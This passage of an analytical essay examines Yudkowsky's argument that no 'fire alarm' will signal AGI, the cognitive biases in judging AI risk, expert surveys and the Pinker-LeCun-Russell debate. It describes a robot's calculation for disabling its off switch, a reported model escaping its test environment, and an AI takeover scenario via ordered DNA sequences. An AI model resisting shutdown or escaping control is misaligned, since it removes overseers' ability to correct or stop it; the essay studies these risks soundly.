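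On this view, people who say they are too uncertain to act may be mistaken about what holds them back. Yudkowsky proposed a test in which they imagine believing that there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years, and that everyone else agrees with them about this and about what to do. If acting feels much easier in that scenario, their hesitation was not really about when AGI would arrive. The test can reveal embarrassment, but other people's agreement is also evidence that the forecast is right, so it might reasonably make someone more willing to act.

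He also argued that a long wait is no excuse for doing nothing, and borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start preparing at once. Anyone who thought preparation should start later could at least say when, and what they would do then.

### Aeroplanes, reactors and a silent panel

The essay's historical cases concern inventors who failed to foresee their own success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away. They flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders knew even less, and most of the world learned from the news about Hiroshima that atomic weapons were possible.

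Yudkowsky gave two reasons for such errors. The people who know the most determine when something is invented, but everyone else judges its difficulty by their own knowledge. People also judge difficulty by their current tools, although he thought a machine learning student could do in a week roughly what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.

Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts in them had overestimated the wait. A commenter in MetaFilter's discussion of the essay (2017) pointed out that AI had the opposite history, since people had been calling it ten years away for decades. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was that far off. His cases therefore support only the conclusion that such a statement carries little information. For example, if experts say "decades away" 95 per cent of the time when it is true and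 80 per cent of the time when the invention is five years off, their saying it multiplies the odds of a long wait by only about 1.2.

To test whether confident experts had a model of progress, Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best score then was between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months a new paper reported about 70, which made the prediction look less safe, although it had not failed.

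Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years, while those asked about "every task" gave the same chance within 44 years. He thought people were saying what sounded respectable. But readers pointed out in the comments that the researchers asked about occupations had first dated several particular jobs. They may have placed each harder job later than the last, and "all occupations" later still. This would explain the gap without social pressure, though it also suggests that the answers were not carefully worked out.

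### Why no AI result would be the alarm

People disagree in advance about how much intelligence a task requires. Yudkowsky argued that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to need less intelligence than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that computers could play chess well without general methods. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously. But someone could still say that Go had been easier than expected, and nobody had records from other civilisations showing how soon AGI follows a victory at Go.

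He also thought that researchers had set themselves criteria that nothing short of AGI could meet. They would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine impressed them in conversation. Their work will never feel easy, because companies pay researchers to do whatever is still hard.

The conversation criterion now looks less demanding than he made it sound. A later commenter on the essay noted that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, art and driving among the proposed signs of AGI, and notes that machines achieved them without any general agreement that AGI was near. Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had surprised forecasters in the extinction tournament, didn't produce such agreement either.

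Some individuals do decide that they have seen enough to act. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a programmer gave several reasons for doing so. The programmer's employer had ordered an end to writing code by hand, a developer had partly withheld a model as too dangerous, and another model had escaped its test environment and hacked an organisation. The last of these seems a clearer sign of danger than an AI playing Go. But the programmer called it a personal fire alarm, and an alarm that only one person hears cannot do what Yudkowsky wanted, which was to make the danger common knowledge so that people could react without embarrassment.

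So far, events support his prediction that no result would settle the matter. They give less support to his claim that people would stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end. One commenter defended this claim with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need

1 ÷ (1/20) = 20 more rolls

before every roll, including the last. But a die has no memory, while research accumulates. If each breakthrough makes the next more likely, the expected wait should shrink, and careful observers can notice this without agreeing on a date.

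### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the project AI Impacts, disputed the comparison. Grace (2021) took no position on whether there would be a fire alarm for AGI, but she doubted that people wait for an alarm before acting, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors did not leave even though a fire alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, some diners wanted to finish their meals, and ten people died in the restaurant.

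Alarms also help in ways that have little to do with common knowledge. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. In schools and offices, they signal that someone in authority wants people to leave. They also give people a reason for caution that doesn't depend on their own judgement. A survey of experts can gradually have some of the same effects.

Grace thought that concern usually spreads in small steps, as when someone asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. She gave examples of people taking precautions without an alarm, such as the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, and the countries that restricted ozone-damaging chemicals after a scientific report in 1976.

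Very small differences between people can determine whether small steps are enough. Suppose 100 people are in a building. One will leave whatever the others do, another will leave once one person has left, a third once two have left, and so on, so all 100 end up outside. But if the second person waits for two others to leave, only the first person leaves, even though the crowd is almost as worried as before. An alarm would empty the building in both cases, so Grace's process can work well and still be much less reliable than an alarm.

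A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that fire alarms may be rare, but that their rarity could be the problem, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and *Challenger* as disasters that gradual concern did not prevent. These cases show that people often respond too slowly, but not that a lack of common knowledge was the cause. Engineers warned openly about *Challenger*, for example, and managers decided to launch anyway.

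Grace's more serious objection is that the experiments may not show a bias against caution. No student was in danger from the smoke, so the groups that stayed were right, if only by luck. Groups may also have good reason to be calmer than individuals, since they can pool what they know. In the seizure experiment, students helped less when others were listening even though nobody could see them, so fear of looking frightened cannot explain every case. Grace suspected that people find it hard to do anything conspicuous in front of others, whether or not it shows fear. She still thought social pressure discouraged caution somewhat more often than it encouraged it.

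Her advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. He thought people should act now because no clearer signal would come, while she thought they should keep weighing the evidence and correct for embarrassment, because the lack of an alarm does not itself make a danger more likely. She is right about this, but someone who already thinks the risk is large enough to act on gains nothing by waiting for others to act.

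Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. They can choose a measurable threshold and a response in advance, without anyone having to admit to being afraid. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people respond to alarms because schools drill them to. An agreed threshold for AI would need the same preparation, or crossing it would start another argument about what it meant.

### Public statements of concern

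Surveys had already found some private concern. In one that Grace helped to run, the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. But respondents do not learn what their colleagues think until someone publishes the results, and even then they cannot see who gave which answer.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

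This counts against part of the 2017 essay. Yudkowsky had predicted that when AGI was one step away, heads of major research groups would still be writing articles calling such worries foolish. Several of the most prominent heads had now publicly endorsed those worries. He was right that others would keep objecting, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

The statement made it widely known that eminent people took the risk seriously, so anyone who agreed had less reason to fear looking foolish. But it gave no probability or date and did not say what anyone should do. Someone who wanted to halt AI development and someone who wanted more safety research could both sign it. It therefore created something close to common knowledge of concern, but not the agreement on what to do that gets people to act.

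It also did little about diffusion of responsibility. Cialdini's advice is to pick out one person in the crowd, but the statement called for a global priority without assigning it to anyone. Someone who had kept quiet out of embarrassment could now agree in public and still expect governments, or other companies, to deal with the problem.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published another public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees know more than outsiders about what their companies are building, which matters if Yudkowsky was right that progress depends on the people who know the most. They may also risk more by signing, so their signatures are harder to dismiss as fashion. A letter like this lets worried employees see that some of their colleagues are worried too, which the students in the smoke experiment could not see about each other.

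A signed letter cannot show how many of the signers' colleagues share their concern. People who did not sign may disagree, fear for their jobs or be unaware of the letter. Pluralistic ignorance can also hide doubt in a workplace where concern is normal, because employees who privately doubt the danger may take their colleagues' signatures as evidence that they are alone.

The responses to such a letter matter because companies might all recognise a danger and still not slow down. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if neither does, and a company that slows down alone scores 0. If racing ahead alone scores 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, even if both know they would be better off slowing down together. A public promise to slow down if competitors do would then have to be checked and enforced. If racing ahead alone scores only 2, each company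 prefers to slow down as long as the other does, so the promise could be enough, provided each believed the other. If a company replies only that it shares the employees' concern, they cannot tell from this which of the two situations the companies are in.

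## From general biases to the claim that AI failure would be underestimated

The errors covered so far can affect how people judge any global risk. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky argued that people are especially likely to misjudge AI, starting from his claim that they conclude too early that they understand it.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not number his steps, but his argument goes roughly as follows.

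1. Hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, but someone could do it by mistake if they wrongly felt sure of what a powerful machine would do.
2. People find it unusually easy to believe that they understand AI when they do not.
3. Many biases get stronger when people have little information.
4. People have little information about AI catastrophes. There are no accident statistics, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precise and well-tested model, like those physicists use to rule out a disaster at a collider.
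5. People's errors about AI catastrophes should therefore be unusually large.
6. Two errors in particular make people too confident about what an AI would do and lead them to underestimate its power.
7. Unless people correct for these errors, they will take too little care over AI.

Yudkowsky's evidence for step 2 was AI researchers' reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them. He did not think the difficulty of AI explained this, because building a star is also difficult, and astronomers have no reputation for promising to do it. He also quoted the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

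These researchers expected too much of AI, which is not the error that step 7 requires. Yudkowsky answered that later researchers could be as wrongly optimistic about making a machine friendly as earlier ones had been about making it intelligent. The analogy is reasonable, since in both cases people expect a good result without knowing how to produce it. But it concerns the people who build AI, and gives little reason to think that officials or the public will underestimate the danger.

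Step 3 has some experimental support, such as the study in which analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general impression of good or bad. But ignorance did not make every stock look safe. It made the good ones look safer and the bad ones riskier. With AI, it could equally lead enthusiasts to underestimate the danger and opponents to overestimate it. Statisticians split error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

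Here bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and variance is how widely the estimates spread. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and half the evaluators say 1 per cent while the other half say 19 per cent. Every estimate is off by nine percentage points, but the average is right. Step 5 can therefore be true even if people do not underestimate the risk on average.

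### Two errors about machines

One error in step 6 is anthropomorphism, which means expecting human traits in nonhuman things. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human minds are so alike. Yudkowsky argued that possible AI systems vary much more, so two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia do. Someone who hears that a machine is intelligent may still imagine being in its place, and so confidently predict its behavior without knowing anything about how it works.

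Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, tested how university students think about God. According to Yudkowsky, the students firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. They then read stories, such as one in which God saved people from drowning, and retold them or answered questions about them. Their answers often implied that God was in one place and did one thing at a time, and they did not notice that they had distorted the stories.

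Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. These students also described it as if it had human limits, though significantly less than the students who read about God did. Yudkowsky concluded that people can consciously believe an AI is unlike a human and still picture it as human.

Westh (2006) argued that the experiments do not support the conclusions researchers have drawn from them. One difficulty is that a story tells one event after another, so people who retell it in order may only be following the story. Anthropomorphism also seems easier to influence than hindsight bias. Barrett and Keil could change the amount of anthropomorphism by making students more aware of their own beliefs, while hindsight bias persisted after explicit warnings.

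The students' mistakes also concerned where Uncomp was and how many things it could do at once, whereas the danger from AI depends more on what it would try to achieve. *Attributes of God* (2016) is a little more relevant, because in its first study people attributed human psychological traits to God more readily than human bodily ones. If they think about computers in the same way, they may accept that an AI has no body and still expect it to feel loyalty or resentment. Compared with an AI without human feelings, a loyal one seems safer and a resentful one more dangerous, so anthropomorphism can push estimates of the risk either way.

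The other error is to think of intelligence as what separates Einstein from an average person. On that view, a more intelligent AI would be very good at chess or mathematics. Yudkowsky wanted people to think of intelligence as what separates humans from mice, which includes the ability to persuade others, plan ahead and invent guns. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that intelligence produced guns. He wrote that on a scale from an amoeba to a human, the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot.

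Yudkowsky cited no experiment on this second error, equating intelligence with book learning. When he wrote, it would probably have made future AI look weak, as he said. But it may also make today's AI look more powerful than it is, because people who make this error may be too impressed by a machine that passes exams.

### How underestimating AI could lead to disaster

In his draft of August 2006, Yudkowsky described three ways in which underestimating the power of intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Someone might build an AI without caring enough what it does, because they think it is too weak to hurt them. The few researchers, grant-makers and philanthropists who worked on existential risks might pay too little attention to AI. Or the wider field of AI might ignore the danger, so that nobody has the tools to make a powerful system safe by the time someone can build one. The printed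 chapter does not mention the grant-makers and philanthropists.

False confidence can also lead to disaster, because researchers might combine methods that work without understanding why they work, and wrongly believe that the resulting machine will be friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself if people know they don't know.

He had some evidence that the field was making no preparations. The Dartmouth proposal did not mention safety, and his search of the technical literature turned up mainly short, unconnected papers on the subject. One exception was a widely used textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called for more research on the risks. But researchers may have neglected safety because they thought powerful AI was too distant for such work to be useful, not because they thought AI would be weak. Some funders have since given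 attention to AI, including Carlsmith's former employer, Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky added that people who underestimate AI's power will underestimate its benefits as well as its harms. They may overlook AI as a solution to other existential risks, which is why he put both "positive" and "negative" in the chapter's title. A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that AI has a probability *p* of doing an amount of good *G*, and otherwise does an amount of harm *H*. Someone who underestimates its power imagines both at a fraction *k* of their true size, and so puts the value of building it at

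*k* × (*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *H*)

Because *k* is positive, it cannot turn a good bet into a bad one or the reverse. People who make only this mistake will be right about whether to build AI but will underestimate how much the question matters.

People who underestimate AI's power will make worse decisions about precautions. If they imagine the harm at a tenth of its true size, a precaution worth five times its cost will look like a waste of money. Underestimating AI's power is therefore a good explanation of why people might take too little care, but a poor one of why they might be too eager to build AI.

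### Which way do the biases push?

The table gives one way each error in the biases chapter could reduce people's concern about an AI catastrophe and one way it could increase it. These are illustrations, and nobody has measured most of these effects for AI.

| Bias | How it could reduce concern | How it could increase concern | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe | Films about hostile machines come easily to mind | Probability |
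| Hindsight bias | Technologies that turned out safe seem to have been bound to | Past disasters seem to have been obvious, so present warnings look equally clear | Probability |
| Black Swans | People assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible | People who have learned to expect surprises take every imagined disaster seriously | Probability, action |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed plan for keeping AI safe sounds convincing | A detailed story of an AI takeover sounds convincing | Probability |
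| Confirmation bias | A developer looks for flaws only in worrying studies | A campaigner looks for flaws only in reassuring studies | Any of the three |
| Anchoring | Estimates stay close to a low published figure | Estimates stay close to a high published figure | Probability |
| Affect heuristic | People who enjoy using AI judge it to be safe | People who dislike AI companies judge AI to be dangerous | Probability, value |
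| Scope neglect | Billions of deaths cause little more concern than millions | A measure that barely lowers the risk gets as much support as one that greatly lowers it | Value |
| Overconfidence | A sceptic is too sure that people will stay in control | A pessimist is too sure that they will not | Probability |
| Bystander apathy | Calm colleagues make the danger seem unreal | Alarmed colleagues make private doubts seem foolish | Action, sometimes probability |

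Scope neglect comes closest to biasing judgment in a consistent direction, because it makes people give the largest disasters too little weight compared with smaller ones. But it would do the same for an asteroid that killed everyone, so it is no reason to think that people underestimate AI in particular.

Yudkowsky saw that the conjunction fallacy could exaggerate the danger in his own work, and he warned readers about it before presenting speculative scenarios in the AI chapter. In one, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, tricks someone into mixing the resulting proteins and develops nanotechnology within about a week. Martin Rees also described errors in both directions in his foreword to the book. He wrote that people worry about tiny risks such as carcinogens in food, but that most had been "in denial" about nuclear war.

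The directions matter a great deal when several biases act together. Suppose that the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each of the ten biases either halves or doubles the odds. If six halve them and four double them, the estimate falls to

odds of (1 × 2⁴) to (9 × 2⁶) = 1 to 36, or about 3 per cent

If six double them and four halve them, it rises to

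odds of (1 × 2⁶) to (9 × 2⁴) = 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent

Only two biases have changed direction. The catalogue doesn't give the directions or sizes, and both depend on who is judging. An investor in AI and someone who has lost a job to it will probably make different mistakes.

### What the argument still needs

The conclusion that people underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe therefore needs another premise. This could be evidence about a particular group, such as a finding that safety officials at AI companies consistently expect fewer accidents than occur. It could also be an argument about AI itself which shows that the risk is high, but then people's estimates can be compared with that risk directly. The biases may explain why those estimates are too low, but they are not further evidence that AI is dangerous.

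Yudkowsky did offer arguments about AI itself. He thought that an AI able to improve its own design might suddenly become much more intelligent, and compared this with the nuclear reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered in the reactor was how many further fissions each fission caused on average. The same small difference can have a large effect over 1,200 rounds of self-improvement:

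1.0006 further improvements from each one: 1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.05

0.9994 further improvements from each one: 0.9994¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

In the first case the rate of improvement keeps doubling, while in the second it halves and the process eventually dies out. Yudkowsky admitted he had no precise calculation for AI, but thought a sharp jump was more likely than not. Whether he was right depends on how AI research works, and Hanson disagreed with him about that.

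Even someone who fully appreciates the power of AI needs a further argument about its goals before expecting it to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky called it the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to conclude that a superintelligence will bake cheesecakes the size of cities because it could. One of his examples was the argument that people should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, which leaves out any reason why it would.

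He sometimes argued from caution instead. One of his reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence was that this is the safer assumption for a designer. A designer can sensibly make that assumption without believing that large jumps are likely, just as engineers can build a bridge to carry 30-ton lorries without believing that such lorries will often cross it.

Colin Allen, a philosopher who has written on machine ethics, responded to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the chapter published in 2012, and criticised its lack of engineering detail. He found little to fault in Yudkowsky's general warnings but thought them about as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky had cited nothing newer than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. Allen also complained that Yudkowsky asked readers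 to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how it would come about.

The last complaint is less fair to the 2008 chapter, which has a section on how AI might improve so quickly. The 2012 version seems to have left that section out, judging from its references. Allen's more important point was that the risk depends on how engineers develop advanced AI. A system that reasons from explicit rules may fail in different ways from one that learns from examples, and an AI developed from self-driving cars may pose different dangers from one developed from military robots. We cannot learn which of these to expect from research on human biases.

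### Explaining the fear of AI

Critics have also used psychology to explain why people are afraid of AI. The sceptical articles that *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites include *The Myth of AI* and *Is AI doomsaying bad science fiction?*

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, accused people who fear AI of projecting a domineering male psychology onto it. *Existential risk from AI* quotes his objection that they assume intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, and his suggestion that AI might instead develop "along female lines", with no wish to dominate. Taken literally, that suggestion also models AI on a kind of human, but Pinker's main point was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not determine what those goals are. Yann LeCun similarly argued that evolution gave people drives such as self-preservation, and that engineers have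 no reason to build those drives into machines.

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would not hate anyone, but he feared that it would be indifferent to people and use the atoms in their bodies for something else. The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as continuing to operate, are useful for almost any final goal. Russell made this case against LeCun in an online debate in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

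The robot's reasoning is easy to write down. Suppose that there is a probability *q* that someone will switch it off before it delivers the coffee, and that disabling the switch takes time, which lowers its chance of success by *c*. If nothing else can go wrong,

chance of success if it leaves the switch alone = 1 − *q*

chance of success if it disables the switch = 1 − *c*

If *q* is 5 per cent and *c* is 1 per cent, a robot that chooses the option with the better chance will disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or want to dominate.

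LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards to the robot's goal. If disabling the switch carried a penalty worth more than four percentage points of success, the robot would leave it alone. This works if the engineers have thought of every way the robot could avoid being switched off. A cleverer robot might persuade the person to leave the room, which the penalty does not cover. Accusing either side of bias does not help settle the disagreement, which is about whether engineers can specify safe goals for very capable machines and whether such machines will pursue goals as single-mindedly as this robot.

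Hanson offered a different explanation in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his blog exchanges with Yudkowsky. He suggested that people worry more about intentional harm than about accidents, which would make them take hostile machines too seriously. Yudkowsky accepted that people have this bias, but thought it distracted them from well-meaning projects that go wrong, which worried him more. People kept asking him instead about villains who might build an AI.

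In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, Hanson attributed much of the fear of AI to prejudice against unfamiliar kinds of mind and a general fear of change. He thought ignorance about future AI makes these fears worse. Yudkowsky had also started from this ignorance, but argued that it would make people too confident. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measured them. Someone who replies to Hanson that AI minds will be very different from human ones still has to show that the difference is dangerous.

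In 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk about why the idea of superintelligence appeals to clever people. He argued that it works like a religion and flatters programmers by making their work decisive for the fate of the universe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* had already addressed this kind of concern in a chapter by James Hughes on how people respond to threats of apocalypse, just before the chapter on biases. When Matthew Graves replied to Cegłowski for MIRI in 2017, he rightly treated the resemblance to doomsday movements separately from the technical arguments.

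Cegłowski also made arguments that did not depend on anyone's motives. He joked that Einstein, though much cleverer than a cat, would struggle to get an unwilling one into a carrier. This looks like the mistake Yudkowsky had described, of thinking about Einstein instead of humans as a species, who breed cats and keep them in cages. But Cegłowski pointed out that human power comes from a whole civilisation, not from individual minds. A person alone on an island cannot make a gun. An AI might need many years of access to people, factories and laboratories before its intelligence gave it much power, and Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and mice does not show how long that would take.

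### Why AI experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 14.4 per cent on average, with individual answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. It also notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of power or some other catastrophe.

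Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because people are answering different questions. If the yearly risk were constant, for example, a 14.4 per cent chance over 100 years would be only about a 1.5 per cent chance over ten. Two people who agreed on the yearly risk could give estimates that differed almost tenfold because they had different periods in mind.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part in the survey. One part asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The table shows average agreement with six of these, on a scale from 1 to 5.

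| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
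| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and wanted AGI sooner. People in the other expected AI to become an agent that humans might not be able to control. But the experts did not all fit into one cluster or the other. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

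The three groups differed surprisingly little over whether AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, the belief that LeCun and Pinker attacked. They differed much more over whether people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. This suggests that they disagree mainly about control. But the safety researchers' figures probably come from only seven people, since every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh.

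Field also asked respondents how well they knew some technical terms. 21 per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than humans), 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

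Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. The correlation of −0.23 is also weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the safety researchers could have produced much of it. If they scored two points higher than the other experts on a five-point familiarity scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

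Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding. At least 14 per cent of the experts expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation without being familiar with instrumental convergence. Some may have worked out the argument themselves, but others may have been imagining how a human would feel about being switched off. The safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other experts.

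Field tested the effect of new information more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts, including Russell's case for concern and a news article that did not mention AGI. Participants became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether deeper knowledge would change people's minds.

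## How later pessimistic arguments explain disagreement

Many people who know the arguments about AI well still disagree with the pessimists, who hold that building superhuman AI with present methods would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Pessimists therefore need to explain this disagreement. In 2008, Yudkowsky explained it by cognitive bias. He named the biases and cited experiments on them. He thought they affected everyone, and he gave examples of his own mistakes.

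We can ask whether, in his later writing, he still named biases and cited experiments, whether he blamed everyone or only particular groups, and whether he suspected himself of the same faults. Over time he wrote less about errors everyone makes and more about skills most people lack and institutions that reward the wrong behaviour.

### A talent for noticing danger

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Coral sorts programmers by how they think about failure. "Happy innocents" imagine only how their system will work. "Ordinary paranoids" imagine attacks and block them. People with a full "security mindset", a term Coral takes from Bruce Schneier, also protect the system against mistakes in their own assumptions.

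Coral's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. Coral asks why not use seven keys, hidden in seven places. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each key. If these chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven only once in 10 million attempts. But a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk would expose all seven keys together, so if there is a one in 100 chance of such a flaw, the risk is at least one in 100. Coral would store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but nobody can easily unscramble. The passwords are then fairly safe even if someone reads the disk.

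The seven keys resemble the long reassurances that Yudkowsky criticised in 2008, but here the weakness is a shared assumption. To find such assumptions, Coral suggests writing down the facts on which a system's safety depends, without words like "enough" or "too hard". "Nobody can guess the password" would become two claims: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of guessing a given password is at most

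10¹² ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,100

The limit of a trillion guesses depends on further facts. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, an attacker using 300,000 connections for a month can make about 780 billion guesses. People can check each of these numbers without discussing anyone's psychology.

Yudkowsky made little use of research on bias in the dialogue. Coral mentions a "standard cognitive bias whose name I can't remember", which leads people to make one big effort against a danger and then stop. For example, they buy bottled water before a hurricane but don't put up shutters. Psychologists call this single-action bias, but Coral cites no experiment on it.

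Coral mostly blames a lack of talent, because some people seem unable to imagine wanting their own system to fail. The inventor of a very weak cipher, when asked what could go wrong, may answer that users who lose their password will never recover their data because the encryption is so strong. Coral thinks that practice helps but that many people, possibly including Amber, will never learn the deeper skill.

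Coral's examples also include the rule that passwords must contain capitals, numbers and symbols. Coral guesses that whoever made this rule popular was thinking less deeply than the person who thought of measuring a password's entropy. A reader objected that checking for symbols is much easier than measuring entropy, and that a programmer's job is to get the feature finished. The rule may therefore be a reasonable response to the job rather than a sign of missing talent.

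Amber asks whether Coral's high self-regard might be due to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their skill. Coral replies that some readers will underrate themselves, and that overconfident people will ignore calls for modesty anyway. This is reasonable advice for anxious readers, but it does not answer Amber's question. A real security expert could answer it by designing a system and inviting colleagues to break into it. But nobody can yet test a plan for controlling superhuman AI on the kind of system the plan is meant to control.

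In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks about a system so new that its builders cannot look up how others have protected similar ones. A logistic curve is S-shaped, so the same improvement raises the chance of success much more in the middle than at the ends. Doubling the odds of success raises a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent chance only to about 0.2 per cent. If a project without the right talent starts near the bottom of the curve, ordinary care will barely help it. Someone who believes the talent is very rare can therefore be almost certain that projects will fail, even those that take safety seriously.

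### Bad incentives and too much modesty

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) came out in the same month as the dialogue. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, the book begins with how often prestigious institutions have harmful incentives, and looks for a middle ground between too much respect for them and the cynicism of most outsiders. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought he could improve.

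Institutions can fail in this way even if nobody in them is biased. Officials may lose nothing personally when their policy harms other people. Or someone may know that a policy is bad but be unable to prove it, like an honest used-car seller whose buyers cannot tell whether to believe him.

How far outsiders should trust their own criticism depends partly on how often institutions get things wrong. For example, a critic might object to 60 per cent of bad policies and 10 per cent of good ones. If ten policies in 100 are bad, she will object to six bad policies and nine good ones, and 40 per cent of her objections will be right. If 30 in 100 are bad, she will object to 18 bad policies and seven good ones, and 72 per cent of her objections will be right, although she is no more skilled.

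The book mainly argued against epistemic modesty, a reluctance to believe that one knows better than others. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky quoted the head of an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. This person mentioned the Dunning-Kruger effect while arguing that people should expect to be wrong about many things. People had begun using research on bias to argue for trusting one's own judgement less, and Yudkowsky was now arguing against taking this too far.

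He thought people could reason about where an institution was likely to fail, check their conclusion when they had the chance, and revise it in either direction, but he did not tell them to trust themselves on everything. A modest reader can accept this and still defer to experts in most cases, because recognising the exceptions takes good judgement. The approach also has limits when applied to AI. Competition could lead AI companies to neglect a danger, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

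### Where the 2022 list puts the blame

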